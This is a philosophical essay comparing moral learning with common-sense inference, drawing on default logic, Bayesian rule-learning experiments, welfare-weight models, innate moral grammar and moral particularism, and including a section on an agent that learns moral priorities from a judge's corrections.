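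Mark Lance and Margaret Little don't require a second principle. They hold that lying is wrong under privileged conditions, which can fail to hold in two ways. Something more important may be at stake, as when a murderer at the door asks where to find his victim, or the principle may have lost its point, as in a game where deception is part of the fun. Their account predicts that if the new player understands what is special about everyday promises, she can recognise the exception without learning another principle.

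Väyrynen observes in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that familiar principles need sharpening to allow for exceptions such as hurting someone in self-defence. He has proposed elsewhere that such principles are hedged, meaning that each holds only where the feature that makes acts of that kind wrong is present. Suppose breaking a promise is wrong because it betrays trust one has invited. Diplomacy players do not invite that sort of trust, so a learner who knew why breaking promises is wrong could predict this exception before encountering it.

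Ravi Thakral classes moral principles with generics, sentences such as "tigers have stripes" that generalise without specifying how many members of a group they cover. A generic can be true even when most of the group are exceptions. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true although most do not, while "books are paperbacks" sounds false although most are. Some generics have no exceptions, such as "bishops move diagonally" in chess, and Thakral compares these with the principle that torturing babies for fun is wrong. On his account, Diplomacy does not make "keep your promises" false, but a player cannot tell from the principle how many exceptions to expect or where they will be.

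Thakral's conclusion conflicts with Horty's. Thakral argues that a generic by itself never supports a conclusion about a particular case. People who accept that mosquitoes carry West Nile virus don't conclude that the mosquito in their bedroom carries it. Likewise, on Thakral's view, someone who knows only that stealing is wrong is not yet entitled to presume that a particular theft is wrong.

This argument applies equally to common sense, since "birds fly" is a generic too. If Thakral is right, people are entitled to expect Tweety to fly because they also know that most birds fly. Horty can accept this, because a default is a rule of inference, and someone may need more than a true generic before adopting one. But it is easier to say what else they need for birds than for promises. Jonathan Dancy doubts that moral presumptions can rest on normal cases greatly outnumbering abnormal ones,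 and anyone who defends moral defaults has to show that they do rest on this or find another basis for them.

### Learning reasons from a judge's corrections

Baum and colleagues describe how an artificial agent could learn defaults and priorities from corrections. The agent uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to reach a goal. Its goal is to carry a package across a narrow bridge as quickly as possible. People wander the same map. They may fall into the water and drown unless someone pulls them out, and the agent knocks a person in if it walks into them on the bridge.

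The agent starts with no moral rules. At each step it applies Horty's test to the defaults it has learnt to work out which moves are permissible, then picks the permissible move that best serves the delivery. A moral judge, either a human or another program, watches the agent. If the agent breaks an obligation, the judge tells it what it ought to have done and why. The agent then adds a default linking that reason to that action, if it doesn't already have one, and ranks that default above the ones it has just followed.

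In Baum and colleagues' example, one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, in the agent's way. The agent has defaults to wait when someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, but no priority between them, so it chooses at random and waits. The judge tells it that it should have rescued the person in the water because that person was drowning, and the agent then gives rescue the higher priority. This may mean pushing the person on the bridge into the water. Baum and colleagues call the situation a moral dilemma and do not claim that this priority is the right one.

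Their paper is an early design and reports no tests. One correction is enough in the example because the judge tells the agent why its action was wrong. A learner who hears only that she did wrong has to find out which feature of the case mattered. The programmers also supply the list of morally relevant facts and specify which moves count as waiting or rescuing.

The design has other limits. The judge gives feedback only when the agent breaks an obligation, so an agent that kept every promise it had made under threat would never learn that it was free to break them. The agent's defaults also lead only to actions, so no default could remove another from consideration. The agent tests every scenario at every step, and with 20 defaults there would be more than a million scenarios. If two judges disagreed about a conflict, the agent could end up ranking each default above the other. Baum and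 colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

### What an outweighed promise leaves behind

Opponents of the defaults view point out that an outweighed moral reason still creates obligations. The woman who rescued the child still owes Emma an explanation, and perhaps an apology and another lunch. By contrast, when people learn that Tweety is a penguin, they just stop believing that Tweety flies, and no obligation remains.

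Horty's logic partly explains this. When the woman rescues the child, the default that she should keep her promise is defeated but still triggered, so the promise still counts as a reason. This fits Ross's view that some considerations always create an obligation, even when a more important obligation overrides it. If she made the promise under threat, the default is not triggered, and she owes Emma no apology for missing lunch. To derive the apology she owes in the rescue case, a defender needs to add only one default, that anyone who breaks a promise that still counted as a reason should make amends.

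A reason for belief can also still matter after it is outweighed. If a reliable witness turns out to be wrong, people want to know what misled him, but they don't owe him anything. There is a real difference here, because morality has rules about making amends and zoology does not. But it is a difference in which defaults people have, and the logic can be the same for both.

Seeing when people make amends may even help a learner. A child might notice that adults apologise when an emergency makes them miss a lunch they had promised to attend, but not when they break a promise that somebody forced out of them. The difference is evidence about which facts outweigh a promise and which cancel it, and a learner gets no comparable evidence from birds that don't fly.

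### Where priorities come from

Ranking moral rules by how specific they are cannot explain why a rescue takes priority over a lunch appointment. So opponents of the defaults view conclude that moral priorities depend on weight or importance, which a learner has to learn separately.

Common sense also needs such priorities, as the example of the bird with the broken wing showed. Nair and Horty point out that people trust a meteorologist's forecast over a passer-by's because the meteorologist is more reliable, and that a soldier obeys a colonel over a major because the colonel has more authority. People also argue about priorities, giving reasons for taking some reasons more seriously than others.

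Horty's logic can represent these arguments by allowing defaults whose conclusions are about priority. A scenario must then pass the test under the priorities that its own defaults support. Moral reasoning requires this because no fixed ranking of promising and helping is correct. Helping a cyclist with a broken leg is a good reason to miss a lunch one has promised to attend, but helping a cyclist with a grazed knee is a poor reason to miss a trial at which one has promised to testify. One default might therefore give promises priority over help when the promise is serious and the injury is slight.

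Priorities between single reasons are still not enough, because reasons can add up. Nair and Horty imagine Max, who is invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time of year. He would not make the trip to see only his aunt Olive or only his aunt Petunia, but he would go to see both. In a logic that only compares reasons in pairs, the inconvenience defeats the reason to see each aunt, so Max stays at home. Maher's platypus rule doesn't help, since it lets several reasons jointly defeat opposing reasons only if each opposing reason is weaker than at least one of them.

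We could treat the presence of both aunts as a further reason with its own priority, but then the learner has far more to learn. Twenty reasons form only 190 pairs, few enough for a judge to correct a learner on every one, but they form more than a million combinations. If each reason had a numerical weight and the weights always added up, 20 numbers would cover all the combinations, but in another of Nair and Horty's examples they do not. Two symptoms each suggest a different disease for which a certain drug is the right treatment, but together they suggest a third disease for which it is the wrong one. Nair and Horty knew of no successful account of how reasons combine.

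The example of the two symptoms comes from medicine, so the problem also arises outside morality. Moral priorities are of the same kind as common-sense ones. Preferring the more specific rule settles many conflicts between rules about animals without further learning, but few conflicts between promises and other duties, so a moral learner probably has more priorities to learn. How many more depends on how regularly moral reasons combine.

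### Broken rules and false rules

Observation seems able to refute a common-sense rule but not a moral one. "Birds fly" would become false if birds lost the ability to fly, but breaking promises would still be wrong even if everyone did it.

One reply is that a common-sense rule can hold despite a great many exceptions, as some generics do. Most mosquitoes do not carry West Nile virus, and only about one tick in a hundred carries Lyme disease, yet people rightly accept that mosquitoes and ticks carry these diseases. But this only partly answers the objection, because "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" would be false if no mosquito had ever carried it, whereas a moral rule could be correct even if nobody had ever obeyed it.

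A better reply is that the objection rests on the wrong comparison. "Breaking promises is wrong" is a claim about which acts are wrong, so a broken promise is evidence against it only if breaking it was not wrong. People do give up moral rules because of evidence like this. Many teachers once believed that children ought not to write with their left hands. Those who changed their minds decided that left-handed writing did no harm and that the rule was mistaken, rather than keeping the rule and treating each left-handed child as an exception.

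This reply may not cover every moral generalisation. Thakral and Arthur propose that many moral sentences with a singular subject, of the form "a good friend keeps her promises", are partly proposals about how people should use words such as "good". Observation cannot refute a proposal, although people can have reasons to reject it.

So moral rules can turn out to be false when tested against cases, much as common-sense rules can. The remaining difference is how the learner finds out about the cases. She can see that a penguin stays on the ground, but she has to judge whether a broken promise was innocent, and her judgement may depend on the rule she is testing.

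### Exceptions and violations

Any bird that cannot fly is an exception to "birds fly", whatever the cause. But a man who promises to meet Emma for lunch and misses it because he overslept has violated the rule "keep your promises". His case would be an exception only if he had a justification, such as stopping to save a drowning child.

A defender of the defaults view can answer that defeating a default takes a reason of the right kind in both moral and common-sense reasoning. A broken wing can defeat the belief that Tweety flies because it keeps birds on the ground, which is a reason to believe that Tweety does not fly. To defeat the obligation to go to lunch, the man needs a reason to do something else. Oversleeping does not defeat it, because it explains why he did not go but gave him no reason to stay away.

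Dancy's idea of default status also fits both moral and common-sense reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that pain is bad by default, which means that a pain needs no further explanation for being bad but does need one for not being bad. Similarly, people look for an explanation when a bird cannot fly but seldom when it can.

This answer supports the claim that one logic can handle both moral and common-sense rules, but the two kinds of rule are still learned differently. A learner who sees ten flightless birds has seen ten exceptions to "birds fly" and can start looking for what they have in common. If she sees ten people break promises, three may be exceptions and seven violations, and their behaviour may not show which are which. If she treats all ten as exceptions, she may wrongly conclude that a promise isn't binding when the person who made it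 would enjoy doing something else more.

To learn the right rule, a learner needs judgments of behaviour as well as observations of it. If she only wants to learn her community's norms, other people's blame and forgiveness supply those judgments, and her task is much like learning which birds fly. Those reactions are not enough if she wants to learn what is right.

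## The view that moral learning is ordinary statistical inference

A child learns from blame which acts other people judge wrong, but she still has to work out the rule behind their judgments. Suppose her father says "Don't!" when she pulls the cat's tail. The rule might be that she may not hurt the cat, that nobody may hurt animals, or that she must also stop her brother from hurting them. All three fit what her father said. The philosopher Shaun Nichols (2021) argues in *Rational rules* that children choose between such candidates using the same general-purpose statistical reasoning they use to learn about non-moral things.

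His theory covers four learned beliefs about rules: that a particular rule forbids doing something but not allowing it to happen, that a new rule will probably work the same way, that people may do whatever no rule forbids, and that some rules apply to everyone and others only to certain groups. If he is right, people can learn these beliefs without a mental mechanism specific to morality.

### The size principle

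Suppose a friend has a four-sided die and a ten-sided die. She rolls one of them out of sight and reads out 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1. Either die could have produced these numbers, but eight rolls of a ten-sided die would probably have included something above 4. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, use this example to introduce the size principle, which says that when several hypotheses fit all the observations, the observations favour the one that allows the fewest possibilities. The formula is

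P(data | *h*) = (1 / size of *h*)ⁿ

where *h* is a hypothesis, its size is the number of different observations it allows, and *n* is the number of observations made. For the eight rolls, the four-sided die comes out about 1,500 times as likely as the ten-sided one, if both were equally likely at the start.

The same formula applies to rules. Suppose a rule against harming a playmate covers four kinds of event: hitting him, tripping him, breaking his toy and taking his lunch. A wider rule also covers standing by while someone else does any of these, which makes eight kinds. A child hears three rebukes, two for hitting and one for taking lunch. The probability of those three is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1 in 512, under the wide rule, so they are eight times as likely if the narrow rule is correct.

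We multiply this ratio by the odds the child gave the two rules beforehand to find what she should now believe. If she thought them equally likely, she should now be about 89 per cent confident in the narrow one. If she thought the wide rule eight times as likely, she should now be undecided. Ten such rebukes would favour the narrow rule by 1,024 to 1, but a single rebuke for standing by would eliminate it, because the narrow rule does not cover standing by.

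Nobody has to tell the child that standing by is allowed. This matters for Nichols's theory because adults seldom say what a rule does not cover. Word learning poses the same problem. A child who hears a new word applied to three Dalmatians, and to no other dog, has reason to think it means "Dalmatian", even if nobody points at a poodle and says the word doesn't apply.

The formula assumes that the violations are a random sample of everything the rule forbids, but rebukes may not be. If the parents also disapprove of standing by but notice only what their daughter does, they would rebuke her for the same three acts whichever rule they held, so the rebukes would favour neither rule. Failures to prevent harm are easy to miss, so a child who relied on the size principle could learn a narrower rule than her parents meant to teach.

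### Inferring what a rule forbids

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed the size principle as an alternative to two other explanations of why people distinguish between doing harm and allowing it: that emotions trigger the distinction, and that people are born with it. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants in the experiments saw examples in which someone broke a rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome. They then extended the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to people who had failed to prevent an outcome.

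Participants drew this conclusion from a single violation. That would be surprising if they relied only on the size principle, since one rebuke in the example above favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. People seem to expect from the start that a rule will be act-based, meaning that it forbids producing an outcome but not allowing it.

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) suggest that people learn from other rules to expect new ones to be act-based. A belief about what kind of rule to expect is an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If nine out of ten rules a child has encountered were act-based, she can start with odds of 9 to 1 that the next one will be, and a single violation raises those odds to 18 to 1.

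In the first study, some participants learnt three act-based rules and others learnt three rules that also forbade allowing an outcome. Everyone then saw violations of a new rule. Those who had learnt the wider rules were more likely to think it also forbade allowing its outcome. In the second study, learning three wider rules had more effect than learning one. In the third, some participants read about laws that punish only what people do on purpose, and others read about laws that also punish accidents. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

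These results show that experience can change the expectation, but not that experience created it, because people could be born with an expectation that a few examples can shift. Settling the matter would take evidence about children who have encountered very few rules, or who grow up where most rules forbid allowing harm.

People also draw conclusions about cases that no rule mentions. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants who learnt prohibitions assumed that anything else was allowed, while those who learnt permissions assumed that anything else was forbidden. Most participants who learnt one rule of each kind assumed that other acts were allowed, though they were less likely to if the act might cause harm. Both assumptions are defaults of Reiter's type, since people make them when they have no information to the contrary.

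People make a similar inference about whether a rule holds everywhere. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people treat agreement as evidence that a moral claim is universally true. This is reasonable for many claims. A child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month can discover from foreign films that this depends on where one lives. But a child among slave owners hears no disagreement about slavery, so by the same reasoning she would conclude that the rules of slavery hold for everyone.

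### Whom a rule covers

Many norms apply only to some people. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to steal from villagers. Some psychologists attribute such norms to an automatic group bias that leads people to assume any rule applies only within a group. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people instead infer from evidence whom a rule covers.

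In one experiment, 480 adults were shown an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. Participants watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were each singled out with the words "This is against the rule." They then judged whether other ribbon-wearers were breaking the rule. The groups behaved identically in every version, and only their relative size changed. If the rule applied to everyone, the four offenders would be very unlikely to all come from a group that made up a fifth of the island, but they could easily all come from one that made up four-fifths.

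Partington and colleagues ran a similar study with 120 children aged 5 to 8. The table gives the share of judgements that extended the rule to the other group. The model's figures are for a learner that starts with no preference between a rule for one group and a rule for everyone.

| Size of the offenders' group | Model | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
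| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults and children aged 7 and 8 responded to group size in the direction the size principle predicts. The 7- and 8-year-olds restricted the rule to the offenders' group in 33 per cent of usable trials when the group was small and in 18 per cent when it was large. Children aged 5 and 6 mostly applied the rule to everybody, whether the group was small or large. But when Partington and colleagues asked children to state the rule in their own words, even the younger ones took some account of group size.

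An automatic group bias cannot explain the effect of group size, and participants leaned the other way, towards rules for everyone. But the model fits their answers only loosely. If we treat the adults' percentages as degrees of belief, as Partington and colleagues do when they compare them with the model, we can calculate what a learner must have believed beforehand. To give the answers for the smallest group, she must have thought a rule for everyone about 240 times as likely as a rule for one group, but for the largest group only about twice as likely, so no single starting belief fits both. As evidence accumulates, it may shift people's beliefs less than the formula predicts, or some participants may have ignored the groups and concluded that the island bans ribbons.

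Partington and colleagues conclude that narrow moral codes may be a problem of "garbage in, garbage out". People who learn that only their own group matters may be reasoning well from bad evidence. This is hopeful for the child in the slave-owning society, because better evidence could change her mind, but she would have to get it from a source other than the slave owners.

### How much each person counts

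Moral learning also involves learning how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model a person's moral outlook as a set of weights on other people's welfare. The value she gives an outcome is

(1 − γ) × her own welfare + γ × the sum, over everyone else, of α × that person's welfare

where γ measures how much she cares about others at all, and α is the weight she gives to a particular person. She does not need to learn a separate α for everyone she meets. Each α is the sum of the weights she gives to the relationships between them, such as being relatives, belonging to the same group or having helped each other, plus any personal attachment.

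Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.3 to relatives, 0.2 to members of her own group and 0.1 to all people. Her brother belongs to all three categories, so his weight is 0.6, while a stranger from another group has a weight of 0.1. If she can give either 6 units of welfare to her brother or 10 to the stranger, helping her brother is worth 3.6 to her and helping the stranger is worth 1, so she will probably help her brother. An observer who doesn't know her weights can then infer something about them from her choice. If she chooses 6 units for her brother over 10 for the stranger, his weight is probably at least five-thirds of the stranger's. This is only probable because the model allows for people sometimes choosing the option they value less.

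Learning a weight for each type of relationship, rather than for each individual, makes the task much smaller. A society of 1,000 people has 999,000 ordered pairs, each of which could have its own weight. The model has six relationships, including a person's relation to herself, so there are only 6,000 weights to learn. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues reduce the problem further by assuming that members of a group have similar outlooks. Their learner uses hierarchical Bayesian inference to estimate the group's average weights and each member's weights together, so she can learn something about the other members by watching one of them.

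In a simulated society of 20 people, the learner saw up to 2,000 choices, mostly by relatives and members of her own group. She quickly worked out how those people weighed each other's welfare but remained uncertain about the other group.

She still has to decide which weights to adopt herself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give her two preferences about her own moral outlook, which they call meta-values. External alignment moves her weights towards those of the people she values, beginning with whoever brings her up. Internal alignment adjusts her weights to match her feelings about particular people. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who grows up with the racial prejudices of his society and then comes to care about Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Suppose Huck's outlook gives Jim a weight of 0.1 and his affection adds 0.5. Huck can narrow the gap between his outlook and his feelings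 by giving more weight to people in general, which also makes him value other black people more.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated successive generations of a society whose members initially valued mainly their relatives and their own group. When 25 per cent of each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, concern for people in general became dominant after three generations. When people mostly became attached to those they already dealt with, this took about ten generations. Without internal alignment, the society's values barely changed, however many attachments people formed.

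These simulations had no human participants, so they show what such learners would do rather than what people do. Not every change is an improvement. In another simulation, a learner who came to hate one member of another group gave less weight to people in general. Huck could also have closed the gap by caring less about Jim, or by treating him as an exception. Unlike descriptive learning alone, the model explains how someone might depart from the code she grew up with, but it has no separate standard for judging whether she was right to do so.

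The philosopher Joshua May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, doubts that this sort of change is statistical learning. He thinks many Americans came to accept gay people after a child or friend they already loved came out, because they could not reconcile that love with rejecting other gay people, and not because they discovered that their sample was too small. Kleiman-Weiner's model partly supports him, since it uses statistical inference to estimate other people's weights but a separate preference for consistency to revise the learner's own. Someone who has worked out her parents' moral outlook can still reject it, whereas working out which birds fly leaves no further decision about whether to agree.

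### Rewarded actions and valued outcomes

A 2013 theory by the psychologist Fiery Cushman draws on reinforcement learning. It distinguishes the value a person attaches to an action from the value she attaches to its outcome. If parents scold a child whenever she hits someone, hitting itself acquires a negative value. If each scolding moves that value a tenth of the remaining way towards the full punishment, ten scoldings move it about 65 per cent of the way. Psychologists call this model-free learning, because the child doesn't need to predict what hitting will lead to. In model-based learning, she predicts the outcomes of her options and compares them. Cushman uses conflict between the two to explain why most people would refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. On his account, pushing someone feels wrong because of its past consequences,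 even to people who agree that one death is better than five. In *Is morality a gadget?*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) notes that researchers have linked model-free learning to deontological thinking, which judges acts by rules, and model-based learning to utilitarian thinking, which judges them by their consequences.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that learning which actions bring punishment does not prepare people for situations unlike any they have met. Nichols adds that parents don't need to train a child like a rat, since they can tell her the rule. May thinks this sets up a false choice between teaching rules and learning from consequences. Parents tell children not to lie but seldom explain the exceptions. A child may learn about white lies by noticing that nobody punishes them and that she isn't hurt when someone tells her one.

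### The case for an innate moral grammar

John Mikhail agrees that moral judgement is computation but denies that children could learn its principles from the evidence they get. He draws on Noam Chomsky's theory of language, which holds that children are born with much of the structure of grammar because the sentences they hear contain too little information to learn it from. On Mikhail's account, a person judging an act first works out, mostly unconsciously, who caused what, which effects were intended and which were side effects. She then applies rules to that description.

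One distinction Mikhail has in mind is between harm that someone intends and harm they only foresee. A boy might make a classmate cry to distract the teacher, or he might set off the fire alarm knowing that the noise will make the classmate cry. Many people judge the first more harshly. Parents hardly ever explain this distinction, and they say "Don't!" in both cases. Yet some studies report that children draw subtle moral distinctions by the age of three. Mikhail concludes that these distinctions must be innate.

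Nichols accepts that the evidence is thin but thinks it is enough. Every harm intended in this way is also foreseen, so a rule against intended harm covers fewer events than a rule against foreseen harm. If all the rebukes a child hears are for intended harm, the size principle favours the narrower rule. Mikhail can reply that this explains only how a child chooses between the two rules. To consider them at all, she must already be able to distinguish what someone intended from what he merely foresaw.

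This reply is strong, but it may not show that anything specifically moral is innate. A child also needs to understand intentions to predict what people will do next, or to tell whether someone dropped a cup or threw it. Even if she were born with that ability, she could use it for both morality and common sense. To show that moral learning is special, Mikhail needs evidence that the moral rules themselves are innate. The experiments on overhypotheses suggest another way a child might come to favour some of those rules.

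Heyes questions the evidence that moral abilities appear too early for children to have learnt them. In a 2007 study, infants of 6 to 10 months watched one shape help another up a hill and a third push it down, and most later reached for the helper. But the helper had appeared alongside an attractive bouncing movement and the hinderer alongside a collision, so the infants might have preferred the shape they associated with bouncing. According to Heyes, only 37 per cent of experiments by other researchers have found the same preference. She accepts that innate contributions are possible but wants researchers to test them against what infants could have learnt.

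### Who supplies the candidate rules

The strongest objection to the statistical view is that, in all these models, the researcher chooses the hypothesis space and the learner only has to pick from it. In the island experiments, the model considers two rules, one for the offenders' group and one for everyone. But the size principle would favour a still narrower rule. When the smaller group makes up a fifth of the island, seven of its members wear ribbons, and the video picks out four of them. By the formula, a rule that applies only to those four is about nine times as likely as a rule for the whole group. Yet only 5 per cent of the rules children stated were about particular individuals. Most children, and the model, rule out such rules before using the evidence.

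An overhypothesis can explain some of this. A person who has found that rules usually apply to groups or to everyone will not seriously consider a rule about four particular Glerks. But she must have considered different kinds of rule to learn which kind is common, so we can ask the same question about those kinds. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave open whether people are born with sensitivity to relationships such as kinship or learn it from a larger set of possibilities. A larger set requires more data and time, and exact Bayesian inference can be intractable in the worst case.

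All of this is also true of common sense. Someone learning about birds also needs the concept of a penguin, and reasons to ignore the possibility that only the birds she has seen can fly. The objection therefore shows that moral learning involves more than statistical inference, but not that it is harder than common-sense inference. To show that it is harder, a critic would have to argue that people have more trouble coming up with the right moral candidates than the right candidates about birds. The slave-owning society may be such a case, if nobody there ever considers a rule that applies to free and enslaved people alike.

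### From ribbons to promises

The rule in these experiments, an island's ban on ribbons, is unlike most moral rules. Partington and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to rules about how one person treats another, or to rules with moral content. They also cite work suggesting that children apply moral norms more widely than conventions. The ban also has no exceptions and never conflicts with another rule, so the experiments do not test how people learn a rule's exceptions or which rule takes priority when two conflict.

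The size principle is much less useful for learning exceptions. Suppose one broken promise in a hundred has a good excuse, such as stopping to help an injured cyclist, and a child hears rebukes only for the other ninety-nine. "Breaking promises without a good excuse is wrong" covers 99 per cent as many events as "breaking promises is wrong", so each rebuke favours it by only 100 to 99. It would take about 207 rebukes to favour the correct rule by 8 to 1, whereas three were enough to separate doing harm from allowing it. The child could learn much faster if she saw adults approve of someone who broke a promise in order to help a cyclist, or if they told her why that was all right. Someone who was told only which birds can fly would have the same trouble learning that penguins can't.

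Wide rules are less of a problem for Nichols's theory. May points out that people often wrong each other by failing to do something, such as repay a debt, apologize or remember a birthday. The theory can explain how people learn rules that cover such failures, because even one rebuke for a failure to act counts decisively against a rule that covers only acts. But May's point means that a good theory must explain how people learn both narrow and wide rules, and most of the experiments concern why people prefer narrow ones.

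### What children learn from other people

In Nichols's theory, the data are mostly what parents and others treat as a violation. May objects that this is not necessarily a good guide to ethics, and that the theory explains least about teenagers and adults who question the rules they grew up with. When people change their minds because someone they trust has done so, we still need to know what changed that person's mind. Railton's learner also has evidence from what people suffer or gain, but the size principle doesn't use it.

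Heyes raises a different doubt, about how much children work out for themselves. She distinguishes learning *about* other people from learning *from* them. A child learns to recognise faces by looking at people, whether or not those people are good at recognising faces. But she cannot learn to read aloud by listening to people who cannot read, because she gets the skill from them. If moral learning is like reading, then what a child learns depends heavily on what the adults around her know, and we may learn little about it from experiments in which people work out a rule alone.

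Adults can pass on a skill in this way without giving lessons. They reveal their moral views in their tone of voice, in what pleases or upsets them, and in the reasons they give. Heyes describes a study in which parents talked through a picture book with their four-year-olds. The parents said equally often that children should help members of their own group and members of another, but they mentioned fairness more often when talking about their own group. The children could have picked up a narrower sense of obligation from this, although the parents probably did not know they were teaching it.

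Both Partington and Kleiman-Weiner argue that children rarely receive explicit moral instruction, and both cite the same analysis of recorded family conversations, which according to Heyes involved two children. If explicit teaching is more common than they suppose, children have more evidence to learn from, which weakens Mikhail's argument and reduces the need for clever inference. Heyes therefore asks for less modelling and more observation of what children hear at home.

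Heyes's view is compatible with statistical inference. A child who notices that her father looks upset has to work out which feature of her behaviour upset him, and the size principle might help. But if children inherit much of their morality, the difficulty of discovering it alone matters less. Heyes gives the example of manioc, a root that contains cyanide. West African children learn from adults how to scrape, grate, wash and boil it safely, and a child who tried to find the method by herself would almost certainly die first. A society might similarly take many generations to find moral rules that no individual could work out in a lifetime, and then teach them to each child in a few years. The cases differ, however, because people who prepare manioc badly poison themselves and their families, whereas a slave-owning code mainly harms people whom the slave owners do not consult.

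## The view that there is no finite set of moral rules to learn

Jonathan Dancy thinks that moral judgement depends neither on applying rules, as Horty's reasoner does, nor on finding them, as Nichols's child does. In his view a few moral principles may be true, but someone with good moral judgement does not rely on them, because a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against an act in another. If he is right, someone who learns morality by collecting rules and exceptions will never finish.

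### One fact in three cases

Holism about reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with funny remarks, is the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. Suppose a woman thinks of a funny remark. Among friends at dinner, its being funny is a reason to make it. When a fire alarm is ringing and her colleagues are slow to leave, its being funny is a reason to keep quiet, because the funnier it is, the longer they will stand around laughing. If the remark would insult one of her friends, its being funny may be no reason at all.

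Dancy distinguishes the parts that different facts play in such cases:

- A *reason* is a fact that itself counts for or against the act, such as the fact that the remark is funny.
- An *enabler* allows another fact to be a reason. The woman's friends have to be receptive to humour before the remark's being funny favours making it.
- A *disabler* stops a fact from being a reason, as the insult does. In Horty's logic this is an undercutting defeater.
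- An *intensifier* strengthens a reason and an *attenuator* weakens it. The remark is more worth making if the mood is too gloomy, and less so if half the table has heard it before.

Some philosophers, including Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz, reply that these facts are all parts of one larger reason. On their view, the whole reason to make the remark is that it is funny, welcome and inoffensive, and this always counts in favour of making it. But a reason made of so many facts seldom occurs twice, so a learner could rarely apply what she had learnt about it in one case to another.

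Holism also covers reasons for belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy points out that if something looks red, this is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks it would be very strange if moral reasons alone counted the same way in every case. His holism therefore does not support the idea that morality is harder to learn than common sense, since on his account both are irregular in the same way and people cope with both.

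He suggests that they cope much as they cope with the word "and". It usually joins two claims, but it does something else in "the smoke rose higher and higher", and something else again in "And what do you think you are doing?", said to a child who is downstairs in the middle of the night. These uses have no common core, but a competent speaker knows a range of them and isn't unsettled by a new one. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of ways it can affect what she should do.

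### Moral competence without a code

Drawing on Aristotle, John McDowell argued in 1979 that moral competence is not codifiable, meaning that no finite set of rules states it in full. He wrote that a person knows what to do by being "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way", not by applying universal principles. If someone tried to write her outlook down as a code, he argued, she would see that the code's answer was wrong in some cases.

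McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Someone has to apply a rule, and a further rule about how to apply it would need applying too. At some point a person has to go on in the right way without another rule, which she can do because she shares interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what with the people who taught her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument, if it works, works for every concept, so it would apply to "bird" as well as to "cruel".

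A more specific claim, the shapelessness thesis, goes back to a paper McDowell published in 1981. It holds that acts that fall under a moral concept share no feature that anyone could state in non-moral terms. Cruel acts, for example, include laughing at a man's stammer, leaving a dog in a hot car and promising a lonely child a visit one does not intend to make. Väyrynen stresses in *Shapelessness in Context* that the thesis is about what is possible in principle, so it does not follow merely from our lacking the words for a complicated pattern.

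The thesis is compatible with supervenience, the widely accepted principle that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Supervenience implies that an exact copy of a cruel act is also cruel, but under this principle, different cruel acts may have nothing in common except their cruelty.

In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) describes an elderly man who puts on a colourful costume and dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer recognises this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances, notice everything they had in common, and still not know why anyone called them pious.

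### How anyone could learn a word without a pattern

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), starts from how people change their moral judgements as they hear more facts. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and decides it was right. She returns to her first verdict when she learns that many more people died as a result. Her judgement depends on facts she could state in non-moral terms.

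Their case against shapelessness, which Tsu sets out in order to reject it, runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn the word "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the wrong acts have something in common, which people picked up from the examples.
4. Moral words apply because of how things are in non-moral respects, so what the acts have in common is a non-moral pattern.
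5. A statement that acts with this pattern are wrong would be a moral principle.

A moral pattern could consist of several alternative features rather than a single one, and it could be enormously complicated. Wittgenstein thought that games have nothing in common, only overlapping resemblances. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that if some games share one feature, others a second and others a third, then every game has at least one of the three.

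Dancy argues against the third premise using the work of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take longer to recognize a penguin as a bird than to recognize a robin as one. On her theory, most concepts have no useful feature that all their members share. People learn the features of typical members instead. So someone might learn "wrong" from typical wrongs, such as betrayal and theft, and judge a new act by how closely it resembles them.

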